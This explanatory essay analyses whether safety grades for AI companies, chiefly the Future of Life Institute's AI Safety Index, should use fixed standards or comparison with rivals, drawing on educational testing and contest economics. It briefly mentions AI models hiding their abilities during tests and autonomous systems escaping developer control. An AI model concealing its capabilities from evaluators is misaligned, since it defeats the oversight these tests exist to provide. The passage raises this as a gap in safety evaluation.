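# Grading AI Companies on Safety: Fixed Standards or Comparison with Rivals

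## What a safety grade for an AI company can measure

Several organisations, most of them non-profits, publish safety grades for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The grades cover how a company handles severe risks from its own technology, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or an autonomous system that its developer can no longer control. The graders work largely from what the companies publish. They assess a company's testing, its policies and who inside it can stop a release, rather than any single product.

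One of the broadest ratings is the *AI Safety Index*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published since late 2024. The fourth edition (July 2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral, and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged the results.

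SaferAI, another non-profit, looks only at a company's safety framework, which is its published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI on 65 criteria, and the best received 34%.

Safety ratings for models are easy to confuse with safety grades for companies, but they measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" on 1 December that measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could do well on that test even if its maker had no plan for a serious accident. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use,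 and they are better for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

Outsiders want safety grades for AI companies because they cannot look inside them, but a grade only partly solves this problem. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Still, a grade summarizes many scattered documents, and Stelling and colleagues give four reasons why this might help. If one company already follows a practice, its rivals can hardly call it impossible. Poor marks may hurt a company's reputation with recruits and regulators. Detailed scoring gives each company a list of gaps to close. Finally, the results can help regulators check whether a framework meets the law, and they can also inform investors, campaigners, and businesses that build on a model and may inherit its liabilities.

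Those audiences don't all need the same information. An investor choosing between companies wants to know which is better, while a regulator wants to know whether a company does enough, and learning that a rival does less doesn't help with that.

### Absolute standards and relative grades

An absolute standard is a fixed description of required practice, and a rater grades each company against it regardless of what the others do. A relative grade depends on how a company compares with the others in the group. Specialists in educational testing call these two approaches "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced", a distinction that goes back to a 1963 article by the psychologist Robert Glaser.

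James Popham, who helped to spread the idea, tells its history in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and compared each one's score with those of earlier trainees. This worked well because the military had limited places and wanted the best people for them. In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and teachers keep revising the material until nearly everyone learns it. Almost all the students then scored near the top, which made comparing them with each other pointless, so Glaser proposed comparing each student with a clear description of the skill instead.

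Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the test words correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the list. The same student might be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well everyone else spelled. The percentile is of little use to a teacher who wants to know whether the student can spell.

Strictly speaking, "relative" and "absolute" describe how a score is interpreted, not the test itself. Popham stresses this in the ASCD article, and SaferAI's ratings support it. Stelling and colleagues interpret scores absolutely when they measure frameworks against practices adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also use the same scores to compare companies with their rivals, by calculating what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any rated company on every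 criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 51%, compared with a median score of 18%.

A cut score is the number at which one grade ends and the next begins, the pass mark included. People often take the cut score to be the "criterion" in criterion-referenced testing. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, argued that this was a muddle. Glaser had described a continuum running from no proficiency to perfect performance, with each point on it defined by what a person there can do. The pass mark came in later, when other writers merged Glaser's language with a separate movement for setting minimum performance levels. (Popham is less sure, and finds both meanings in the 1963 article.)

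Describing good practice is a separate job from deciding how much of it is enough, and Glass thought people could only do the second arbitrarily. In one of his examples, from a second-grade reading test, 56% of pupils correctly marked the word "firm" among three similar words, while 88% correctly marked "girl". A pass mark of eight out of ten would therefore be harsh or lenient depending on which words the tester picked. A pass mark for AI companies has the same weakness, since its severity depends on how demanding the descriptions of good practice are.

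Adequacy is the level of risk management judged sufficient for the danger a company's models pose. This level may differ from the pass mark. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D in the area of the July 2026 Index that covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Although these grades are above an F, the Future of Life Institute reports that panelists judged the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate".

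### One set of scores, graded two ways

The Index converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's overall grade is the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. The Future of Life Institute describes its grading scales as absolute, with the same expectations for every company.

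Suppose the institute had instead graded on a curve, which assigns grades by position in the group. In the simplest kind, the grader decides in advance what share of the group gets each grade, such as an A for the top fifth, so someone always gets the top grade. In *Norm-Referenced Grading Approaches*, Parkes and Zimmaro advise college teachers not to grade on a curve. For those who must, they recommend a version that uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

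The University of Illinois' *Relative Grading* describes a method in which the teacher finds the middle of the group and gives a C to everyone within half a standard deviation of it. Students in the next full standard deviation above that range get a B, and those above them get an A. Students in the next full standard deviation below the C range get a D, and those below them get an F.

The nine scores have a mean of about 1.27 and a standard deviation of about 0.80. An A starts at about 2.47 (1.27 + 1.5 × 0.80), a C covers scores from just under 0.88 to 1.67, and a company fails only if it scores below 0.08.

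| Company | Score | Letter on the Index's fixed scale | Standard deviations from the mean | Letter on a curve around the mean | Letter on a curve around the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | +1.7 | A | A |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | +1.3 | B | A |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | +0.9 | B | B |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | +0.1 | C | B |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | −0.5 | C | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | −0.5 | D | C |
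| xAI | 0.65 | F | −0.8 | D | C |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | −1.0 | D | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | −1.2 | D | D |

Anthropic's grade rises from a C+ to an A, and the three companies that failed now pass. Every column uses the same evidence and the same expert opinions of it.

Anthropic's A on the curve shows that it scored well above the group's average. Its C+ on the fixed scale doesn't show this, since a C+ alone could be the best grade awarded or the worst. But the A doesn't show how well the group did as a whole. If all nine scores were halved, the curved grades would stay the same, because the mean and standard deviation would halve too, while on the fixed scale Anthropic would drop to a D+ and six companies would fail. If every score rose by a full point, the curved grades would again stay the same, but on the fixed scale Anthropic would rise to a B+ and no company would fail. An industry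 could therefore become much safer or much more reckless without any change in its curved grades, as long as the companies changed together. Cal State Fullerton's *Three Systems for Grading* warns that a class graded on a curve may realise it will get the same number of each grade even if everyone does poorly.

Curved grades also depend on who else is in the room. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies partly by their place on a public leaderboard of model performance and partly so as to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection. Those are sensible choices for a survey of the industry, but on a curve they would prop up the leaders. Take out xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the mean of the remaining six rises to 1.67 while the standard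 deviation falls to 0.69. An A now requires about 2.70. Anthropic slips to a B and Meta from a C to a D, with nothing changed at either company. (Nobody gets an A in this smaller group, which can happen with the standard-deviation method. With fixed shares the A would still go to Anthropic.)

The grades also depend on whether the mean or the median is used as the middle. The University of Illinois procedure calls for the median when the two differ, as they do here. The median is 0.88, which is below the mean because three fairly high scores pull the mean up. Using the median changes four of the nine letter grades, as the last column of the table shows, and OpenAI joins Anthropic with an A.

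Fixed scales also have awkward cutoffs. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+ by 0.02 points. But readers can see where the cutoffs are, and rivals' scores can't change them.

### Choosing a company and deciding whether any is safe enough

A rater who grades the nine companies against a fixed standard gives up very little comparative information, because the scores can still be ranked, with ties where two are equal. Letter grades alone lose some of that information, since xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all get an F. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute reports both that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top" and that three companies failed.

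Scores can't be recovered from a ranking. The order from Anthropic down to Mistral fits the actual scores, but it would fit just as well if the nine companies' scores ran from 4.2 down to 3.9, or from 0.3 down to 0.1. Knowing how many standard deviations each company is from the mean restores the relative size of the gaps, but doesn't show whether the whole group is near the top or the bottom of the scale. To find how far a company is from adequate, a reader needs its score on a fixed scale and an agreed point on that scale that counts as adequate, and a ranking provides neither.

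Employers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Measuring Job Competency* (1991), from a National Research Council committee on the performance of military personnel, finds that comparing applicants with one another helps rank them but gives little information about how well any of them will do the job. To judge that, an employer has to refer scores to an outside scale of what the job requires.

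People can use a safety grade to choose among companies or to decide whether any company is safe enough. A ranking is enough for a firm that has already decided to buy an AI system, or an engineer with three job offers, though it helps to know the size of the gaps. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are a hundredth of a point apart, while Google DeepMind and Meta are more than two thirds of a point apart. A legislator considering limits on the whole industry, or a buyer who could choose not to buy, needs to know whether any company is safe enough, and a ranking cannot show that none of them is.

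A company's rank among its rivals is easy to confuse with how safe it is. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, describes Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. That is a fair reading of its rank in the July scores, but it omits the experts' grade, which was a C+. Krishan puts "safest" in quotation marks in the headline and contrasts it with a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Someone who heard only that Anthropic is the safest AI company would learn that it ranked first, but not how safe it is.

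A fixed scale is better than a comparison with rivals for deciding whether any company is safe enough, but only if its standard rises as AI systems become more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. More capable models need better precautions, so a company that built a similar system without changing its safety practices could keep the same score on an unchanged scale even though it was further from adequate than before.

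## What the theory of grading and contests predicts

A company that expects to be graded may change its behaviour beforehand. Economists have modelled such responses since the early 1980s, mostly for employees competing for promotion and students sitting exams. They wanted to know when people work harder to beat each other than to meet a fixed standard, and when the reverse is true.

### Two companies and one safety measure

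Suppose two identical AI companies each decide whether to adopt a safety measure that costs 4, without knowing what the other will do. A rater then ranks them. First place is worth 6 in customers, recruits and goodwill, and a tie is worth 3 to each company.

A company whose rival does nothing nets 2 (6 − 4) if it adopts the measure and comes first, but gets 3 from a tie if it also does nothing. If the rival adopts the measure, the company nets −1 (3 − 4) by adopting it too and 0 by doing nothing. Doing nothing is better either way, so neither company adopts the measure.

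If a fixed standard replaces the ranking, a company passes by adopting the measure, whatever its rival does. If passing is worth 6, adopting nets 2 and doing nothing nets 0, so both companies adopt.

The ranking does better when no company can meet the bar. Suppose the companies can afford only a small measure, which costs 1 and leaves them below the bar. If they are graded against the bar, the measure earns nothing, so no company adopts it. If they are ranked, a company that adopts it alone nets 5 instead of 3.

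| Measure and reward | Net gain if the rival does nothing (adopt / don't) | Net gain if the rival adopts (adopt / don't) | What both companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 4, ranking | 2 / 3 | −1 / 0 | Nothing |
| Costs 4, bar within reach | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | Adopt |
| Costs 1, ranking | 5 / 3 | 2 / 0 | Adopt |
| Costs 1, bar out of reach | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Nothing |

The top half of the table is a little unfair to rankings because adopting a measure earns a company less under the ranking than under the bar. The gain is always 3 under the ranking, whether the measure turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie, and 6 under the bar. If first place were worth 12 and a tie 6 each, the ranking would motivate the companies exactly as well as the bar does, so their idleness in the first row is due to the size of the prize.

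There is some reason to expect the prizes to differ, though, because a regulator can approve every company that passes, while only one company can advertise itself as the safest. In the example, the prizes under the bar total 12 when both companies pass, while the prizes under the ranking never total more than 6.

### Rank-order tournaments

The general version of this comparison comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). In the model, two workers each choose how much to invest in skill. A worker's output is q = μ + ε, where μ is skill and ε is luck. Skill costs C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the last. The worker with the higher output gets a prize W₁, and the other gets a smaller prize W₂. The workers don't communicate or collude, and neither knows who the opponent will be.

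A little more skill changes the result only when luck would otherwise leave the two workers almost level. Write g(0) for how likely that is (strictly, the probability density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck). In equilibrium each worker invests until

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more skill. The right side is the gap between the prizes, multiplied by the chance that a little more skill decides the contest.

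Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, while their overall level affects only whether anyone enters. Effort also depends on luck. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves the incentive unless the employer doubles the gap. In a safety ranking, luck includes anything other than a company's precautions that affects its score, such as which experts sit on the panel.

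An employer can get the same effort without a rival by paying the higher prize to anyone whose output exceeds a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen show this for risk-neutral workers, who care about their average pay and not about how much it varies. In the two-company example, raising first place to 12 likewise makes the ranking and the bar equivalent.

So in the simplest model a ranking and a standard work equally well, and any reason to prefer one has to come from a complication. One complication is that some work is hard to measure. Lazear and Rosen point out that firms usually pay salespeople by what they sell, because sales are easy to count, but let executives compete for promotion, because an individual executive's work is hard to value. AI safety looks more like executive work, because an expert can often tell that one company's plan for testing dangerous capabilities is better than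 another's without being able to say how much either plan reduces the risk.

### Comparing companies to filter out shared difficulty

The best-known argument for comparing people with their peers is that comparison provides information. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparison is useful only for extracting information.

His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the underlying rule, which he calls the informativeness principle. A reward should depend on an extra piece of evidence only if it provides more information about what the person did. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should then make the homeowner bear the same amount of the loss after any burglary, because the size of the loss provides no further information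 about the precautions.

A rival's result passes this test when the same outside conditions affect both rivals. If everyone in a class does badly, the exam was probably hard. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out in *Prizes and incentives* that it is very difficult to set grade boundaries in advance for an exam of unknown difficulty, while percentiles adjust automatically. With enough students, the class average shows how hard the exam was.

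But a comparison also adds the rival's luck to the result. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) describes competing in a tournament as being judged against a random standard. Let σ² be the variance of each contestant's own luck and τ² the variance of the conditions they share. A score measured against a fixed standard has a noise variance of σ² + τ². In a comparison with one rival, the shared part cancels but both contestants' own luck remains, so the variance is 2σ². The comparison is less noisy only if τ² is greater than σ².

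Green and Stokey prove a more general version for risk-averse workers, who dislike uncertain pay. The employer does best by paying each worker for their own output if no shared conditions affect it, but a tournament does better if shared conditions vary enough. With a very large group, a tournament works about as well as if the employer could observe those conditions directly. The employer also doesn't need to know how variable the conditions are, which helps when they keep changing.

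AI companies all depend on the same immature science of testing, and the same experts grade them. Lazear and Rosen describe a supervisor whose bias affects every worker similarly and so does not change their ranking. A harsh panel in one edition of the AI Safety Index would likewise lower every company's grade on the fixed scale, which a reader might mistake for a decline in safety, but the order of the companies would stay roughly the same.

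A lenient panel poses a different problem. In their survey of this literature, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) model an evaluator who sometimes records two poor performances as two good ones. In a tournament the mistake doesn't affect the workers' pay, since they tie either way and split the prize. If the mistake happens often enough, a tournament is cheaper for the employer than separate bonuses. That suits an employer who only wants to motivate people, but someone who relies on a safety grade would want to know that both performances were poor.

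In these models, the shared conditions are also beyond anyone's control, and the comparison serves mostly to show how hard each person tried. This would be fair to AI companies if the goal were to decide which of them deserved credit. But if no company can reliably tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities during tests, ranking the companies against each other leaves this shared failing out of the grade while the danger remains.

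The companies can also respond to a shared difficulty, for example by delaying a release until the tests improve. Holmström raises a similar problem about oil executives. Filtering the oil price out of their pay would remove luck, but he advises against filtering it out fully because that would distort their investment decisions, which ought to take the price into account. AI companies likewise ought to take the state of testing into account.

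### Students who care only about rank

Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, found that absolute grades can motivate students better than a curve, even when students care only about outranking one another. In their model, each student chooses how hard to work, chance affects the score, and the reward is standing in the class. An absolute grade can still confer status, since a student with an A outranks everyone with a B.

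Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that absolute grading motivates these students better than a curve, provided that their scores are independent. The result holds both for a class of similar students and for one with widely different abilities. (They also find that broad grades often motivate better than exact marks.)

The model fits AI companies in one respect, because a company that wants to call itself the safest is seeking status, and a fixed scale lets it earn some. The independence condition fits them poorly, because the companies share a panel, rely on the same science, and can copy each other's policies. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which method is better for AI companies, and Green and Stokey's results suggest that the case for comparison gets stronger as shared conditions become more important.

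### When the contestants know each other

Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants can't collude and don't know whom they will face. AI companies know who their rivals are, can read each other's published policies, and have already appeared together in four editions of the Index. This matters because a ranking gives them a reason to jointly limit their effort on safety.

In the third row of the table, both companies adopt the small measure and each nets 2. If neither had adopted it, they would still have tied, and each would have netted 3. Fleckinger and colleagues show that relative evaluation creates this kind of prisoner's dilemma when the parties act separately and only once.

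Repetition can remove the pressure to compete. Suppose the rater publishes a new ranking every year without end, the measure costs 1 each year, and a company values next year's reward at a fraction δ of this year's. If both companies hold back, each gets 3 a year, for a total value of 3/(1 − δ). A company that adopts the measure alone nets 5 in the first year, but its rival then adopts it too and each nets 2 a year from then on, so the total value to the first company is 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good whenever δ is two thirds or more. The companies can do this without a secret agreement, as long as each expects its rival to match any improvement.

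Under a fixed standard that both companies can meet, they don't gain by both holding back. If they do, each gets 0, when each could have had 2 by adopting the measure that costs 4.

Fleckinger and colleagues cite a fruit farm where the average picker's productivity rose by 50% after the farm stopped paying pickers relative to each other and paid them for their own work. Under the old scheme, the pickers could watch each other and had kept the pace down together. AI companies have other reasons to take precautions, including fear of accidents and lawsuits, so the farm is better evidence that collective slackening can happen than of how much to expect from them.

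The more companies there are, the harder it is for all of them to hold back. If nine tied companies split a prize of 6, each gets two thirds of a point, while a company that alone took the small measure would net 5. But only a few companies may be competing for first place, given how far Meta trailed the top three in the July 2026 scores.

Large gaps also weaken a ranking's incentive to improve, even without collusion. Suppose one of the two companies starts two small measures ahead, and each can add only one before the next edition. The leader will stay first and the follower second whatever they do, so the ranking gives neither a reason to add a measure. By contrast, Alibaba Cloud, just behind Z.ai, could gain a place with a trivial improvement.

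Lazear and Rosen find that contests between people of unequal ability are generally inefficient, because one type invests too much and the other too little. When everyone's ability is known in advance, they recommend a handicap, as in golf. A handicap might motivate a weak company, but it would be strange in a safety grade, since a careless company poses the same risk to the public whether or not it started at a disadvantage. To keep tiny gaps from deciding the ranking, it may be better to count a company as ahead only if it leads by some minimum margin, which Nalebuff and Stiglitz find usually improves on a simple contest.

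Group size affects effort in another way. Brownback (2014), in *A Field Experiment on Effort Allocation under Relative Grading*, gave students in a large economics course at the University of California, San Diego, pairs of quizzes, one graded on a curve within a group of 10 and the other within a group of 100. The top 70% of each group got the high grade. Students spent 5% more time on the quiz with the larger group. Brownback's explanation is that a large group resembles the whole population, so students can better predict the score needed for the high grade. In a group of 10, a few unusually strong or weak classmates can move the cutoff. Nine AI companies are much closer in size to the small group, although the measured difference in effort was modest.

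A rater who uses a ranking has to decide which places to reward or punish. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) shows that moving prize value to first place always raises effort when each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last. *Optimal grading contests* (2022) finds that the grading scheme that gets the most effort out of participants depends on how abilities are distributed, but always identifies the best performer. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, however, find that with many equally able contestants, a penalty for coming last motivates better than a prize for coming first. Penalising last place has some appeal for AI safety, since one careless company could cause a disaster however good the leader is. But a company can escape last place by being slightly less careless than one rival.

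Rankings can also discourage companies from helping each other. Holmström warns in his Nobel lecture that comparing people who work together may harm their cooperation. If an AI company publishes a good method for detecting dangerous behaviour, its rivals can adopt the method and catch up in the ranking. Under a fixed standard, the rivals' improvement does not affect the company's grade.

### A bar at the wrong height

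Brownback notes that a teacher who sets a fixed threshold too high or too low may get minimal effort from students, and that a teacher who doesn't know what the students can do may therefore prefer a curve. Under a single fixed safety standard, a company gains nothing by improving if it cannot reach the standard or has already met it. A ranking can still reward improvement in both cases, provided that a rival is within reach.

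It is harder to decide how high to set a standard for AI companies than for students. A teacher wants effort and can lower the standard to get it. A safety rater who lowers the standard because no company can meet it may certify inadequate precautions, but a standard as high as the danger requires may not motivate any company.

Graders can solve this problem by separating the pass mark from the rest of the scale, so that companies get credit for improvements below it. If the small measure costs 1 and lifts a company one step up a fixed scale, and readers reward that step with 2, the company nets 1 by adopting it, even though it remains far below the pass mark. Lazear and Rosen similarly argue that an employer can do better by combining a fixed standard with payment for each unit of output than by using either alone.

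The argument against unreachable bars therefore applies mainly to pass-or-fail grading. A fixed scale with several failing scores can reward a weak company's first improvements without implying that they are sufficient. This works only if someone outside the company cares about the difference between failing scores.

### Choosing what to measure

The choice between ranking and a fixed standard also affects which questions a rater should ask. James Popham and T. R. Husek worked out the consequences for educational tests in a 1969 article, *Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement*.

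A test designed to rank people needs their scores to spread out. If a fraction p of test-takers get a question right, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is largest when half get it right and zero when everyone or no one does. Designers of such tests therefore drop very easy and very hard questions. They prefer questions that strong test-takers tend to get right and weak test-takers tend to get wrong.

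A test of mastery has to cover what people are supposed to know. Popham and Husek argued that its designers should keep an important question even if everyone answers it correctly, because everyone may have learned the material. They also argued that the usual statistics for reliability, the consistency of a test's results, can make a good mastery test look poor when nearly all the students have mastered the subject, because those statistics depend on differences between people.

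Suppose experts consider ten precautions essential for AI companies. Every company takes the first three, none takes the next three, and the companies differ on the last four. A rater who only wants to rank the companies can drop the first six without changing the order, but the scores will change. A company that takes all of the last four will score 100% on the short list and 70% on the full one, while a company that takes none of them will score 0% on the short list and 30% on the full one.

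The three precautions that no company takes can't help rank the companies, but they may be the most important ones for a regulator to know about. Leaving them out would hide the failings that the whole industry shares, so a rater who reports against a fixed standard has to include them. The rater also has to include the three precautions that every company takes, so that readers can notice if a company later abandons one.

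The choice of companies can also distort a rater's judgment of the questions. Woodson points out in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales* that, in classical test theory, the statistics for a question's difficulty and its power to separate people depend heavily on the group that took the test. If a rater tried out questions on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone, a question about a precaution that all three take would look worthless, although it might separate them sharply from the other six.

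Specialists never fully agreed on how to build criterion-referenced tests. *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972), a conference paper, criticized definitions for differing so much that the same test could count as criterion-referenced under one and norm-referenced under another. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, attributed later disagreements to how much weight theorists gave to setting absolute standards versus specifying what a test should cover. An AI safety rating needs both, since even a strict pass mark is little use if the list of precautions omits those that no company has yet adopted.

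## How the AI Safety Index sets its letter grades

The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade on a curve, but reviewers can still grade companies by comparison, for instance by giving the most careful company a B and working down from there. Whether the Index holds companies to an absolute standard depends on what material its reviewers see when they choose the grades.

### From indicators to a letter

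Staff at the institute started the July 2026 edition by choosing 37 indicators, each covering one practice or result, such as whether outside experts can test a model before its release. They kept 35 from the previous edition and added one on companies' responses to serious incidents and one on military use of their models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The existential safety domain covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

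After choosing the nine companies, the staff collected evidence until 3 June. Most of it came from documents the companies had published, along with press reports and scores on public safety tests. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies rarely disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

The staff put all this into grading sheets, one for each domain. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it and a table with one column per company. In the row on biological and chemical risks, the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are hundreds of words long and describe which tests the companies ran and how, while the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned".

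Seven outside experts then graded the domains closest to their own fields. Each reviewer gave every company one letter grade per domain and could add a short justification. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer could decide how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

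Reviewers can weight the indicators as they like, but the six domains count equally towards the overall grade. In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute printed the domain scores as well as the letters. Anthropic scored 2.5 for risk assessment, 2.8 for current harms, 2.15 for safety frameworks, 1.0 for existential safety, and 3.7 each for governance and information sharing, which average 2.64, a C+. A company that is open about its work can therefore make up for poor preparation. On risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety alone, Anthropic would have averaged 1.88, a C-.

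### What the letters stand for

In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute writes that the grading sheets used scales based on "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings". It made the same claim in July 2025. An absolute standard needs a description of what each grade requires, so readers can check the claim by looking for one.

The first edition had such descriptions. In the grading sheets of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), reviewers could read what each letter meant in the domain they were grading. Slightly condensed, the scales for three of the domains were:

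| Grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed understanding of all risks and their likelihood, with outside verification | Guarantees that risk stays socially acceptable, with reliable outside enforcement | Strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe |
| B | Very rigorous, state-of-the-art testing in all risk areas, with outside assurance | Protects society with a high degree of confidence, with robust outside oversight | Will very likely prevent catastrophe |
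| C | Serious effort with notable limitations | Will probably protect society, with outside oversight that encourages compliance | Will probably prevent catastrophe |
| D | Not enough to gauge the level of risk | Might protect society, or is still in development and unpublished | Might reduce some large risks |
| F | No serious attempt | No plan for a framework, or one that cannot prevent unacceptable risk | No strategy, or a useless one |

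These standards are absolute but loose (the institute called them a "rough grading rubric"), so much depends on the reviewer's judgment. One expert might take "probably" to mean a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and another might want 90%. The letters also measure different things in different domains. A company can earn a C for risk assessment by making a serious effort, but it earns a C for its safety framework only if the framework will probably work. The overall grade averages these two kinds of C, and no description defines the result.

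The July 2026 standards are harder to find. The methodology chapter describes them as absolute but does not explain what an A or an F requires, and neither do the introduction to the grading sheets or the Future of Life Institute's web page for the Index. In 2024, the scale for risk assessment appeared between the list of indicators and the evidence. In July 2025, the table of contents for that domain still ended with an entry titled "Grading". The equivalent table in July 2026 has no such entry and is followed by a summary of Chinese regulation.

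In July 2026, reviewers could compare companies with outside standards, because their sheets quoted relevant passages from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The indicator on testing for dangerous capabilities, for example, appeared next to the European code's requirement that signatories run at least state-of-the-art evaluations. But the Future of Life Institute writes that this mapping of rules to indicators "does not prescribe grading thresholds", and it encouraged reviewers to treat the laws as one reference point among several. Two reviewers could therefore follow the instructions and still give a B and a D to a company that met every quoted requirement.

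### Do the grades fit the 2024 scale?

Reviewers didn't always follow the written descriptions when they had them. By the 2024 edition, all six companies had promised at an AI summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks, but Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had not published theirs. The sheet lists the missing frameworks as still in development, which is a D on the scale. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute in its survey response that it was writing one. Yet each of the three averaged 0.35, halfway between an F and a D-, so at least some reviewers must have given an F. Perhaps they doubted that promising a framework counted as having a plan for one.

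Some July 2026 grades look generous by the 2024 scale. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for the extreme risks of future systems. That description meant an F in 2024, but all three companies got grades in the D range. The Future of Life Institute says they scored above the rest only because they had done more research in the area and given more support to outside researchers. Reviewers may have given that credit on an absolute scale, since both activities are indicators in the domain, or they may have wanted to separate the leaders from companies that had done almost nothing.

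Anthropic's B- for its safety framework is harder to explain. In 2024, a B required a framework that protects society with a high degree of confidence, under robust outside oversight. The July 2026 panel found that companies rarely put numbers on the thresholds in their frameworks and that independent oversight was weak across the industry. One reviewer thought Anthropic had undermined every company's framework by retreating from its promise to pause development unilaterally. On the 2024 scale, those comments would fit a C at best. The institute may have rewritten the scale since then. If it hasn't, the reviewers most likely graded by intuition, and some were probably rewarding Anthropic for having the most detailed framework of the nine.

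### Where the Index compares companies

Choosing the indicators involves some comparing of companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute included "high signal value" in its selection criteria, meaning that an indicator should reveal substantive differences between companies. In 2024 it left out precautions when the evidence couldn't distinguish one company from another. Popham and Husek said designers build tests for ranking people this way. The approach risks hiding failings that the whole industry shares.

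The Future of Life Institute has kept some indicators that almost no company satisfies. One is whether a company runs human uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people to do something harmful. The July 2026 panel found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review. It also found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. These two indicators do little to rank the companies, so keeping them is good evidence that the institute wants to measure more than rank. The index omits other important practices because outsiders can't see them. For example, it doesn't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, which they rarely disclose.

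Choosing companies by their place on a leaderboard of model performance determines which ones reviewers see side by side, but it doesn't make the grades relative. A reviewer who has just read "Not Mentioned" in three columns may find it hard to judge a long, detailed entry on its own merits. The Future of Life Institute made comparison even easier in the 2024 sheets by colouring some cells to mark the best or worst in class.

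In 2024, the institute also told reviewers that it would add a third of a grade step for xAI and Zhipu AI, reasoning that stronger models probably pose more risk and the industry's leaders should therefore meet a higher standard. It later dropped the bonus to keep the grading simple, and says that this didn't change the ranking. The idea had some merit, since on a single scale, two companies with the same precautions get the same grade even if one has a much more dangerous model, unless the reviewers adjust for the risk themselves.

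The advice to companies comes after the grading, so it can't affect the grades, but it does affect what companies aim for. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". It also advised xAI to bring its draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but both of those had earned only a C, so xAI could have followed the advice and still been far from adequate.

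Naming a rival can be a convenient way to describe an absolute standard. The panel considered a public whistleblowing policy a basic expectation in safety-critical industries, and OpenAI's policy showed that an AI company could publish one. The institute named no rivals in its July 2026 recommendations. It told companies to make their thresholds measurable, for instance, and told OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers.

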